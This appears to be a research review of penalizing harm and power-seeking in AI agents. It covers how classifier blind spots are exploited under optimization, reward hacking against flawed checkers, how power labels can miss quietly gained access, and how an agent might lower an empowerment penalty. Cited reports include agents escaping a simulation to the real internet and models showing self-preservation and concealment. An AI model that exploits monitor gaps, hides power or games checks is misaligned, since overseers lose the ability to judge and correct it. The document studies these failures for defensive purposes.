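True harm is lowest with three plans, returns to its starting level with 21, and then keeps rising. Predicted harm stays near zero during the entire increase, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem. With 100 plans, the agent is about four times as harmful as the starting policy, but the ban still prevents most of the harm an unrestricted agent would do. With 1,000 plans, the ban prevents almost none of that harm.

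If reward were unrelated to harm, the final plan would be a random draw from the unflagged plans, about 0.6% of which are harmful. That share would stay the same however many plans the agent drew. The classifier and its recall are identical in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from harmful plans earning higher rewards.

Better recall delays the problem. At 99% recall, the chosen plan would still be harmful 9.5% of the time with 100 plans and 63% of the time with 1,000. Cutting misses to a fifth allows about five times as many draws for the same harm, but KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so it can increase by only about 1.6 before the harm returns to the same level. A hundred draws correspond to a KL divergence of about 3.6, well within the range that Gao and colleagues explored.

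Programmers face a similar problem when they sample programs until one passes a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) generated 200 programs for each task in a coding benchmark and accepted the first one that passed the benchmark's tests. A correct program earned 1 point, and a program that passed these tests but failed a more thorough set lost between 0 and 8 points. Even when computation was treated as free, the best limit on the number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for errors was large enough, the best limit for some models was zero.

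Their procedure accepts any program that passes, so it has no equivalent of the extra reward that harmful plans earn. Results got worse with more attempts because the tasks that needed many attempts tended to be hard, and hard tasks produced more faulty programs that passed. An agent that searches for the unflagged plan with the highest task reward could face this problem in addition to a reward that favors harmful plans.

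Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs that passed the tests were more often faulty when weaker models wrote them, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicates the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on three coding benchmarks. So the error rate of a set of tests depends on which model wrote the programs. A harm classifier's recall probably also depends on which policy produces the harmful actions, so recall measured on one policy is a less reliable estimate of recall on another.

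### Random and exploitable errors

In the flagged-plans illustration, harm returns because selection can pick plans that the classifier misjudges. Researchers have studied when this happens with checkers that mark a language model's answers as right or wrong during reinforcement learning. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a harm classifier missing a harmful action, and rejecting a right answer corresponds to a false alarm.

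Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed checkers whose errors are random. They define *J* as the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If *p* is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, then in their simplest model

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ*(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever *J* is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and a lower *J* only makes this take longer. If *J* is negative, wrong answers take over. Experiments with real models roughly support the claim that random errors do limited damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the peak reward only from 0.892 to 0.869, although each figure comes from a single run.

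For a penalty, *J* is the classifier's recall minus its false alarm rate. If errors are random, the average penalty is *w* × *J* larger for a harmful action than for a harmless one, so the errors only reduce the effective penalty weight. The social influence classifier described earlier has a recall of 87% and a false alarm rate of about 10%. If its errors were random, it would work like a perfect classifier with 77% of the weight, and the developer could compensate by raising the weight by 30%.

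But a trained classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a policy that happens to find a harmful action the classifier misses can repeat it undetected. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of repeatable error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals, using an accurate checker that they had altered to make specific mistakes.

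One altered checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin its answers with this word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving early. When the accepted word was "python", the model wrote code-like text with made-up outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the unaltered checker.

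Egashira and colleagues trace the outcome to two factors: how often the starting policy shows the behavior that triggers the error, and whether that behavior tends to go with right or wrong answers. One checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. Making it accept errors in only one direction led to a less accurate model, even though the checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training. The one-sided errors apparently pushed the model steadily toward overestimates or underestimates.

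For a penalty, the corresponding factors would be how often the starting policy takes harmful actions that the classifier misses, and how much more task reward those actions earn than the alternatives. Recall doesn't measure either one. A developer could estimate both before training by having people label a sample of the high-reward actions that the classifier passed, though this becomes expensive if misses are rare.

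False alarms did less damage in these experiments. When a checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. An agent trained with a penalty might learn to avoid wording that triggers false alarms. This is harmless in itself, but the same training could teach it to reword harmful actions to avoid the penalty.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one of their cases, which involved natural errors, incomplete programming tests accepted some faulty programs, but the share of these programs did not grow over 800 training steps. In another case, five of ten training runs against the same yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The other five did not collapse, so chance can decide whether a policy finds an error it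 can exploit.

### Heavy tails in errors and rewards

Rare but extreme errors raise a different concern. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a proxy score equal to true utility plus an error, with a KL penalty holding the policy near its starting point. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and utility is not, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in utility.

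Such a policy acts normally nearly all the time. With a small probability *c*/*t*, it produces an output whose score exceeds *t*, which adds at least about *c* to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed score, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence approaches zero as *t* increases. If instead the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises utility without limit.

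Two open reward models appeared to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme outputs and found one so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 units of KL divergence. Doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. They did not search all possible outputs, so more extreme ones may exist.

A classifier that outputs a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, which rules out heavy-tailed errors. A cost model with an unbounded score lacks this protection, so a policy might find an output with an enormously negative cost and use it to offset real harm elsewhere.

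The task reward can be heavy-tailed as well. Kwa and colleagues give financial returns as an example of a heavy-tailed reward. A fixed penalty can then fail even with a perfect classifier. Suppose the classifier subtracts *w* = 10 from the reward of each harmful plan, and the agent only accepts plans with a net reward above *t*. A harmful plan then needs a task reward above *t* + 10. If harm and pay are unrelated, the penalty multiplies a harmful plan's chance of acceptance by

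$$\frac{P(R > t + 10)}{P(R > t)}$$

With normally distributed rewards, this ratio approaches zero as *t* rises, so a more demanding agent is less likely to accept a harmful plan. If instead the probability of a reward above *x* is 1/*x*², the ratio is 0.25 at *t* = 10, 0.83 at *t* = 100 and 0.98 at *t* = 1,000. The penalty here matters less as the agent becomes more demanding, because a large enough reward easily exceeds it. A ban avoids this problem because no task reward can offset it.

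Light tails alone don't guarantee that optimization keeps helping. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of utility. But as an agent requires higher scores, nearly all the outputs that qualify have utility between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. Average utility approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among these outputs, those with utility closest to 1 need the smallest errors to qualify. Further optimization therefore stops helping, whereas it would keep raising utility if the errors were independent of utility.

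They suspect that some dependence between error and utility explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline even though reward models seem light-tailed. A penalty model could have a similar weakness if it judged clear cases well but was erratic on some borderline type of action. The lowest harm scores might then go mostly to actions of that type.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal only at the start

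*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy encounters. Laidlaw's *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* describes the base policy as the behavior the designer had in mind, or the behavior that supplied the training data. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

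In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help manage simulated highway traffic. Average speed is a good proxy for short travel times when everyone drives like a human. But a policy trained to maximize average speed made the self-driving cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

When a proxy and a goal are jointly normal, as in the noisy-estimates illustration, selecting for a positively correlated proxy always improves the goal on average. Hacking in this sense requires the relationship between proxy and goal to change in rarely visited regions, as it does in the flagged-plans illustration. Among the initial plans there, the correlation between being flagged and being harmful is 0.97, yet a plan chosen from 1,000 draws is almost always harmful and unflagged.

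Laidlaw and colleagues proved a bound on how far this can go. Let *G*<sub>true</sub> be the optimized policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy, and *G*<sub>proxy</sub> its gain in average proxy reward. Both gains are in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. If *r* is the correlation, then

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

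*χ*² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of situations and actions. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy does things the base policy rarely does. For best-of-*n*, it is *n*²/(2*n* − 1) − 1.

The bound applies to the flagged plans if each harmful plan counts as a true reward of −1 and each flagged plan as a proxy reward of −1. It guarantees that harm stays below its starting level for up to five draws, though harm actually stays below that level for about 20. At 100 draws, the bound allows harm as high as 51%, while the actual figure is 39%. The bound is conservative, but it gives a reasonable idea of how quickly even a correlation of 0.97 stops being useful.

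The theorem also suggests that KL divergence between action choices is a poor measure of optimization for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy with only slightly different dosing habits led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Limiting how much the dosing could change produced policies that at best roughly matched the base policy. Limiting the combinations of glucose levels and doses instead reduced the shortfall in true reward by about a third. A chatbot that gives one response per prompt doesn't have this problem, which may be why KL divergence worked well in the reward-model experiments.

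### How penalties differ from reward models

Most harm classifiers output a bounded score, so an agent can gain at most *w* per action by getting the classifier to pass it. Once an action scores as harmless, its penalty can't fall any further, whereas a reward model's score can keep rising. In one of the arithmetic experiments, the checker was accepting nearly every answer after about 50 steps, and learning stalled. A penalized agent could keep learning at this point because it would still have a task reward to pursue, so a flat harm score doesn't show that harmful behavior has stopped changing.

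A bounded score can also fail to reflect the size of a harm. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. Similarly, if a moderate harm already brings the classifier's score near its maximum, a catastrophe adds hardly anything to the agent's penalty.

The scaling formulas have no variable for the penalty weight. When the weight is very large, the agent is trained almost exclusively to lower the classifier's score. This is close to the reward-model setting, so the formulas are most likely to work there if the score is continuous. When the weight is near zero, the classifier has almost no effect on the agent. For weights in between, a fitted pair of coefficients *α* and *β* would describe only one weight and one environment. Replacing the weight with a constraint doesn't remove the difficulty because, as Laidlaw and colleagues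 point out, constrained training moves the problem from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights.

Harmful actions are usually rare, which makes the classifier's miss rate, its most important error rate, hard to measure. If a test set contains 100 harmful actions and the classifier catches 95, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 2% to 11%. In the flagged-plans illustration, harm would then reach 50% after somewhere between about 60 and 420 draws. Adding thousands of harmless examples would make the estimate of the false alarm rate more precise, but not the estimate of the miss rate. Because harmful actions are rare, entire types of harm may also be missing from the training data, and misses on those types would be easy to repeat.

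Unlike a reward model trained on comparisons, a harm classifier learns from absolute labels, so its score has a meaningful zero and the developer can set a level at which training should stop reducing it. This removes one cause of endless optimization, but it helps only to the extent that the classifier's zero corresponds to actual harmlessness.

Absolute labels also change how results depend on the amount of data. The counting argument that Aouad and colleagues used for comparisons also works for *M* labeled actions, with *M* in place of 2*M*. However, their method for approaching the limit needs a ranking, and yes-or-no labels can't rank the harmless actions. Their result also concerns how far the best choice can exceed the average, whereas a penalty's success depends more on whether the labels cover the harmful actions that earn high reward.

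In many cases, the starting policy already does little harm. If 1% of its actions are harmful, even a perfect penalty can lower that figure by only one percentage point, while errors in the penalty could raise it by up to 99. An early improvement like the one in the reward-model curves might then be too small to see, and an experiment might show only flat or rising harm. This is another reason to compare the agent with one trained without a penalty.

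A low starting level gives some protection. If only 1% of plans in the flagged-plans illustration were harmful, true harm after 100 draws would be about 5% instead of 39%. But harm would still return to its starting level after about 20 draws, because the number of draws this takes depends almost entirely on the miss rate. At 87% recall, it would take about eight.

The model Rad and colleagues analyzed also predicts that the last traces of harm are slow to remove. The remaining harm eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* with false alarms and 1/*t*² without them, where *t* is training time. Reducing it tenfold would therefore take about ten times as much training with false alarms, but only about three times as much without them. In their model, a behavior that the starting policy never produces stays absent, so a truly harmless starting policy would not learn harm by this route. This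 is less reassuring for an agent that plans over many steps, because real training can combine familiar steps in new ways.

Finally, a penalty model's errors can correlate with the task reward. In the noisy-estimates illustration, suppose the classifier tends to underestimate the harm of high-reward plans, with a covariance of −0.3 between its noise and the task reward. At a weight of 0.4, predicted harm would fall by 0.85 instead of 0.39, while true harm would still rise, by 0.34. The correlation here mainly makes the agent look safer than it is. It has a much larger effect in the flagged-plans illustration, where the link between the classifier's misses and the task reward determines whether true harm stays at 0.6% or approaches 100%.

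Combining several classifiers could help if they fail on different inputs. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and scored each response by the lowest of the five scores. With a quarter of the labels wrong, using the lowest score eliminated overoptimization in best-of-*n* with up to 12,500 samples, while averaging the five scores did not. With reinforcement learning, using the lowest score also required a small KL penalty to eliminate overoptimization.

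A developer could do the same for harm by using the highest score from several classifiers. If two classifiers in the flagged-plans illustration each caught 95% of harmful plans and their misses were independent, true harm at 1,000 draws would be 22% instead of 99%. If they missed the same plans, the second would add nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that they provided only about two independent votes. Classifiers trained on the same few examples of harm may share even more of their errors.

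### Which parts of the scaling laws should carry over

The effect of independent noise should carry over most directly, since the derivation is the same for a penalty: predicted harm will usually fall by more than true harm. Larger classifiers and more varied labels should help, because missing fewer harmful plans allows more optimization before harm returns. Limiting optimization should help too. Best-of-*n* can make a behavior at most *n* times as common, so if missed harmful plans make up 0.5% of the starting distribution, ten draws can't raise their share above 5%.

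The formulas themselves probably do not apply to penalties. The best-of-*n* formula eventually falls without limit, while the share of harmful actions can't exceed 100%. In the flagged-plans illustration, harm falls, rises and then levels off, and a parabola can fit only part of that curve. The point where harm is lowest depends on the penalty weight and on how much reward missed harm brings. Coefficients fitted to classifiers of different sizes in one environment would therefore help little in predicting results in another, where different actions are rewarded. The square-root law for comparisons also has no obvious equivalent for rare absolute labels.

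It is not known whether a typical penalty leads to a turning point. Independent noise doesn't produce one, but a blind spot where the reward is high can produce one after three draws. Real classifiers have both noise and blind spots, and Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the largest gap in research on checkers. The experiments they reviewed are also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most tasks were mathematical.

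The effect of the policy's ability is also unclear. A more capable policy might find more of the classifier's blind spots, but it might also find more harmless ways to earn a high task reward, which would leave it less to gain from exploiting the blind spots. Separating these possibilities would require measuring true harm at several stages of training, with and without the penalty, starting from the same policy.

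## What power labels count and what they miss

Measuring true harm requires a standard to compare the classifier with, and the MACHIAVELLI annotations provide one for power-seeking in text games. The benchmark's games are choose-your-own-adventure stories in which the player reads a scene, picks an action from a short list and moves to another scene. Mujtaba and colleagues report more than 572,000 scenes in total, or over 4,000 per game on average.

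The annotations cover four kinds of power and thirteen kinds of ethical violation, such as lying, stealing and spying. They also cover disutility, which counts the scenes where the player makes other characters worse off. For power, annotators judged the following:

| Power label | What annotators judged |
|---|---|
| Physical impact | How much the player's actions physically affected the scene |
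| Money | How much the player's actions affected it economically |
| Well-being | How well off each character in the scene was, including the player |
| Social influence | How strongly the player directly influenced other characters, and how many |

Each question is about a single scene. Mujtaba and colleagues describe the well-being label as a measure of influence over others' well-being, but the question's wording doesn't separate what the player caused from what merely happened.

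To get a policy's power score, researchers add up the scene scores along each playthrough and average over *k* playthroughs:

$$\mathrm{Power}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\left[I_{\text{phys}} + I_{\text{money}} + I_{\text{well}} + I_{\text{social}}\right](c_{i,t})$$

Here *c*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> is scene *t* of playthrough *i*, *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of scenes in that playthrough, and each *I* is the score for one kind of power.

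Suppose the player is a junior merchant in a harbor town. The table gives invented scores for two ways of playing a three-scene story.

| Scene | Loud player | Score | Quiet player | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shouts down a rival at a guild meeting | Social 2 | Volunteers to keep the guild's records | 0 |
| 2 | Spends all their savings on a feast for the dockworkers | Money 1, well-being 2, social 1 | Offers to lock up at night and receives the key to the harbor office | 0 |
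| 3 | Wins a fistfight outside a tavern | Physical 2 | Persuades the aging harbor master to let them draft his orders | Social 1 |
| Total | | 8 | | 1 |

A policy that plays each way half the time has a power score of 4.5. The formula is a sum, so a longer story usually has a higher score even if the player behaves the same way from scene to scene. Mujtaba and colleagues report scores relative to that of an agent that picks actions at random, whose score they set to 100. A score of 100 therefore means as much labeled power as random play, not an absence of power.

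### Power as an ability

The benchmark's formula adds up acts, whereas the definition from Turner and colleagues concerns what an agent could achieve from a situation *s*. In symbols, it is

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

*V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the most total reward the agent could collect from *s* onward if its goal were *R*, and the average runs over many possible goals. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front converts the total into a value per step. With random rewards between 0 and 1, as in the earlier example, an agent that can move directly to any of *m* lasting outcomes has a POWER of *m*/(*m* + 1).

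Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define empowerment as the most information that an agent's choice of action *A* could carry about the state *S*′ that follows:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Empowerment is a maximum over all possible ways of choosing actions, so it also depends on what the agent could do. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues open with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

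In the harbor story, the loud player ends up broke and back in the same job. The quiet player can remain a helpful clerk, but can now choose instead to favor their own ships, shut out a competitor or sell shipping news to a neighboring port.

| | Loud player | Quiet player |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled power | 8 | 1 |
| Lasting outcomes within reach | 1 | 4 |
| POWER | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 2 bits |

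A penalty on labeled power would favor the quiet route. If it moved an agent to that route, labeled power would fall by seven eighths while both measures of ability rose.

These measures can also disagree. Empowerment depends on how many steps ahead one looks, and Turner and colleagues give an example where it keeps changing with whether that number is odd or even. POWER depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to reach a particular dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER.

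*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can either let a person flip seven switches that are irrelevant to all four of the person's possible goals, or let the person reach any of those goals. With the switches, the person has eight choices at each of three steps, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. Being able to reach any of the goals gives only 3.7 bits. An agent could similarly have high empowerment over details that nobody cares about.

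Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments without irrelevant switches, each with 50 states. Empowerment and a score based on the chance of attaining each goal ranked roughly four in five pairs of states the same way. One pair of measures agreed on the single best state 58% of the time, and another pair 42%. This is substantial agreement, because random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, though the paper compares it to a coin flip. Power has no single accepted formula, but the proposed measures seem to agree often enough to make it worth measuring.

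### Where labels and real power diverge

Turner and colleagues use the game Pac-Man to illustrate why survival is a form of power. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible end states, so most goals favor staying alive. A character who quietly avoids being fired also keeps many options open, but annotators who judge the impact on the scene would have little to score.

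Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the administration site of a simulated online store, so language-model agents had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. The agents earned no reward for doing this. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.154 bits for typing a valid password and −0.112 bits for an invalid one. True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can. The difference between valid and invalid usernames, which give no access on their own, was not statistically significant. Typing a password has almost no physical, economic or social impact at that moment, so this gain in access would probably score near zero on MACHIAVELLI's questions.

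**Information.** *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent believes it has from the control it actually has, and argues that an agent gains control by understanding its environment better. MACHIAVELLI counts spying as an ethical violation rather than a form of power, and reading records the player is allowed to read would normally count as neither.

This omission could matter because Mujtaba and colleagues found that, when they steered agents toward or away from particular behaviors, labeled power and violence tended to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying. They suggest that the stories often offer a milder form of wrongdoing as the alternative, such as deceiving someone instead of killing them. An agent that avoids labeled power might therefore spy more and gain information that the power labels don't count. However, killing's inverse relationship with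 deception and spying was weaker when they steered agents to reduce harm, which is what a penalty is meant to do.

The social label covers direct influence over characters in the scene, so it may not yet count an ally who will repay a favor ten scenes later. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment, too, misses indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions. POWER could in principle include allies, because other characters are part of the environment and their help changes what the agent can achieve.

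Labels can also count acts that add no lasting power. In one scene that Mujtaba and colleagues reproduce, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his water and other supplies but leave him alive. Killing him has the greater physical impact, but taking the supplies probably does more to expand the player's later options.

Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent can move between two situations in either direction, in a single step that always succeeds, the POWER of the two situations differs by at most 1 − *γ* times the range of possible rewards. With *γ* = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. In the harbor story, the merchant who already has the key gains almost no power by opening the office door, because getting the key already provided that power. Annotators are more likely to notice what the merchant does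 inside.

Scoring a wider range of acts would help with some of these cases. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for five kinds of behavior that went beyond the task: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealment. After they used human labels to correct for scoring errors, the models' rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5%. The scoring detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the method catches overt cases. But it still scores acts, so it could miss power that a model acquires while doing its assigned job.

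### Why a perfect classifier would leave the gap

A better classifier can't correct the labels it learns from. In the harbor story, even a perfect classifier would score the loud player 8 and the quiet player 1, so a penalty based on it would favor the quiet route. A classifier that flagged the key by mistake might do better. An oracle agent would also favor the quiet route, so its results bound how far a penalty can reduce labeled power, but not how far it can reduce real power.

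More annotations of the same kind wouldn't capture what the labels miss either. Averaging over more annotators removes individual mistakes, but all of them answer the same questions about the same scene. Before training their classifiers, Mujtaba and colleagues also discarded examples on which crowdworkers disagreed. This makes the labels cleaner, but subtle gains in power may be especially common among the discarded examples.

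Asking a language model to judge power directly is not an easy fix. Song and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a formal definition of empowerment and statistics about each state in two simple games, and its scores were 10 to 25 times too high. The size of this error is hard to interpret because they compared scores from 0 to 10 with values in bits. Ranking situations correctly would matter more for a penalty.

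The experiments by Gao and colleagues can't measure the equivalent gap because their gold score also came from a model. If that model had a consistent bias, the gold score could rise and fall in the same way, and the bias wouldn't show in the curves.

Measuring the gap between labeled and real power requires a score that doesn't come from the labels. In a small simulated world, researchers could compute POWER exactly, have people label written accounts of an agent's actions, and train a classifier on those labels. They could then train agents against the classifier and track predicted, labeled and real power at each stage.

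### Whether visible acts are a good enough guide

A defender of the labels could reply that power usually becomes visible in ordinary play. Players who collect money, keys and allies tend to use them, and authors tend to write scenes in which they are useful. The quiet merchant would start to score as soon as they drafted an order that hurt a competitor. The labels, summed over hundreds of scenes, could therefore track real power fairly well, even if they record each gain late. Power that an agent never uses may also do less harm.

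Some evidence supports this reply. Song and colleagues estimated agents' empowerment, a measure of their control, on four simulated websites. On three of the sites, agents with higher estimated empowerment generally earned higher rewards, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, although the comparison included only four models. The fourth site, a store where tasks also required reasoning about prices, showed no clear relationship.

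One model had fairly high estimated empowerment on a simulated copy of Reddit despite doing poorly at its tasks. In about 40% of its runs, it left the simulation for external websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say this artificially inflated the estimate. But for a safety researcher, access to the real internet seems like a genuine increase in reach, which the task scores did not reflect.

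A more serious weakness of the reply is that it concerns play without a penalty. Two quantities can be correlated under normal behavior and stop being correlated once training optimizes one of them, as in the highway example from Laidlaw and colleagues. A penalty on labeled power favors playthroughs where the agent gains useful power without visible acts. Training may find such playthroughs in games where quiet access to power is enough to score points, but not in games where the agent must use its power openly, because the labels will record that use.

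Researchers could test this by having the same strong player continue games started by two different agents. They would train one agent without a penalty and the other with a penalty based on the true annotations, so that classifier errors don't affect the result. They would save both agents' games at the same stage of the story, since most stories offer fewer options toward the end. The player would then take over every saved game with randomly assigned goals, such as reaching a certain ending.

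The new player's average success rate would be a rough estimate of real power, loosely similar to POWER and independent of the power labels. The defender would be right if this rate fell along with labeled power. But if labeled power halved while the success rate barely changed, the penalty would mostly be hiding power. The goals should include some that the game doesn't reward, because POWER depends on the choice of goals.

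Estimating empowerment from existing records would take less work, but the records may contain too few playthroughs. Song and colleagues used 800 to 1,600 for their simple games, whereas Mujtaba and colleagues generated ten per agent. The estimate would also measure the information carried by the actions the agent tends to take, rather than the maximum that Salge and colleagues define. An agent that always makes the same choice in a given situation would therefore have a true value of zero on this measure, however much access it had.

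This second problem would get worse if developers trained on the estimate. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) already uses empowerment as a training signal to make assistants increase the empowerment of the people they help. A developer could instead penalize an agent's own estimated empowerment, which would avoid the need for power labels. But the agent could lower its score by becoming more predictable, while keeping every key it had collected.

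## Text-game agents trained with an artificial conscience

Researchers can use labeled text games to measure how far a penalty lowers labeled harm or power, even if the labels miss some real power. Because the actions are already annotated, they can measure an agent's behavior without relying on the classifier that steers it. Comparing this agent with an oracle agent, which is penalized using the annotations instead of a classifier, shows how much the classifier's mistakes worsen the results.

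### Jiminy Cricket

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues tested an artificial conscience on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 Infocom text adventures played by typing short commands. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labeling where an action helps or harms the player or someone else. Each label has a severity from 1 to 3. For example, killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2 and eavesdropping is a 1.

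Along routes that experts wrote for finishing the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labeled immoral. This makes the games a useful test, because a classifier's misses are most damaging where harmful actions earn task reward.

GPT-2, a small language model, proposes commands to the agent, and a second network learns each command's value from the game's points. The conscience is a classifier that subtracts 10 from that value if it scores the command above 0.39 for immorality. At this threshold, it flags about 10% of harmless commands.

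The classifier was weak. It was right 63.4% of the time on a hard test of everyday moral judgments. Given one immoral and one harmless command from the games, it scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time. The table shows how the agents behaved at the end of training. Immorality is the total severity of harms to others in a playthrough of up to 100 actions.

| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
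|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The oracle lowered immorality by 3.00, and the learned conscience lowered it by 1.23, about 41% as much. Neither reduced the agent's progress much. The paper's text reports a 64% reduction for the learned conscience, but the figures in its table give 39%. The text also reports lower immorality in 23 of the 25 games, while the table shows it in 22. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half of the total reduction. Across the other 23, immorality fell by about 26%.

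These figures allow a rough check for exploitation. If the agent had learned to favor harmful commands that the classifier misses, immorality should have fallen by less than the classifier's recall would predict. The paper doesn't report recall at the chosen threshold, but it can be estimated. Suppose the scores of harmless and immoral commands follow normal distributions with the same spread. A 72.5% chance of ranking a pair correctly then means that the two averages are 0.85 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 10% of harmless commands lies 1.28 standard deviations above the harmless average, so

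$$\text{recall} \approx \Phi(0.85 - 1.28) \approx 33\%$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. Immorality fell by 39%, slightly more than this estimate, so the results show no sign of exploitation. The check is too rough to rule out a mild effect, partly because immorality counts severe harms more heavily and recall does not.

The agents were also weak optimizers. They completed less than 4% of each game on average, and training without a conscience raised immorality only from 2.75, the level of an agent with random action values, to 3.13. A stronger player would reach more situations where harmful actions earn reward, and would have more chances to find ones the classifier misses.

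### Where the penalty acts

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared several ways of applying the same classifier. Reward shaping deducted 0.5 points for each flagged action, and another method subtracted ten times the classifier's raw score from the action value.

| Method | Immorality with the classifier | Immorality with the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping with a threshold | 1.90 | 0.13 |
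| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Policy shaping with raw scores | 2.42 | not tested |

Agents trained with reward shaping still showed a good deal of immoral behavior even with perfect labels, so classifier errors explain only part of the method's weaker result. A deduction of 0.5 can be smaller than the points a harmful action earns, and the agent has to take the action before it can learn from the deduction. Policy shaping discourages the action before the agent has tried it.

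Raw scores caused a different problem. If two harmless commands score 0.05 and 0.15, the second loses one more unit of action value than the first, which could change the agent's choice. With a threshold, both would keep their full value. The agent with raw scores completed only 3.08% of the games.

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the main comparison with five training runs per game and counted harms without weighting them by severity. The conscience lowered the harm score by 37%, from 2.35 to 1.48, which is close to the original result.

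Ammanabrolu and colleagues also gave the conscience agent a command generator trained on more varied examples of play. The classifier and its penalty stayed the same, but harm rose from 1.48 to 2.16, undoing nearly four fifths of the conscience's benefit. Completion rose only from 3.39% to 3.62%. They conclude that the new examples biased the agent toward harmful actions. The wider range of commands may also have included more harmful ones that the classifier misses. The paper doesn't test the new generator without a conscience, which would help separate these explanations. Either way, a penalty that works well with one set of available actions may work much less well with another.

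Their own agent, GALAD, uses moral judgments before the agent starts playing. The command generator learns by imitating recorded games, and a much larger model, Delphi, estimates how likely each recorded action is to be bad. The training loss for action *a* in context *c* is

$$L = \lambda\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{bad} \mid c, a)\bigr)\,L_{\text{imitation}}$$

where *λ* is a constant. The generator therefore learns little from actions that Delphi considers bad, and seldom proposes similar ones. GALAD had a harm score of 1.26 and completed 3.76% of the games, better than the earlier conscience agent on both measures. Adding policy shaping with a smaller moral model brought no further improvement. Adding reward shaping with that model raised harm to 1.53 and cut completion to 2.45%.

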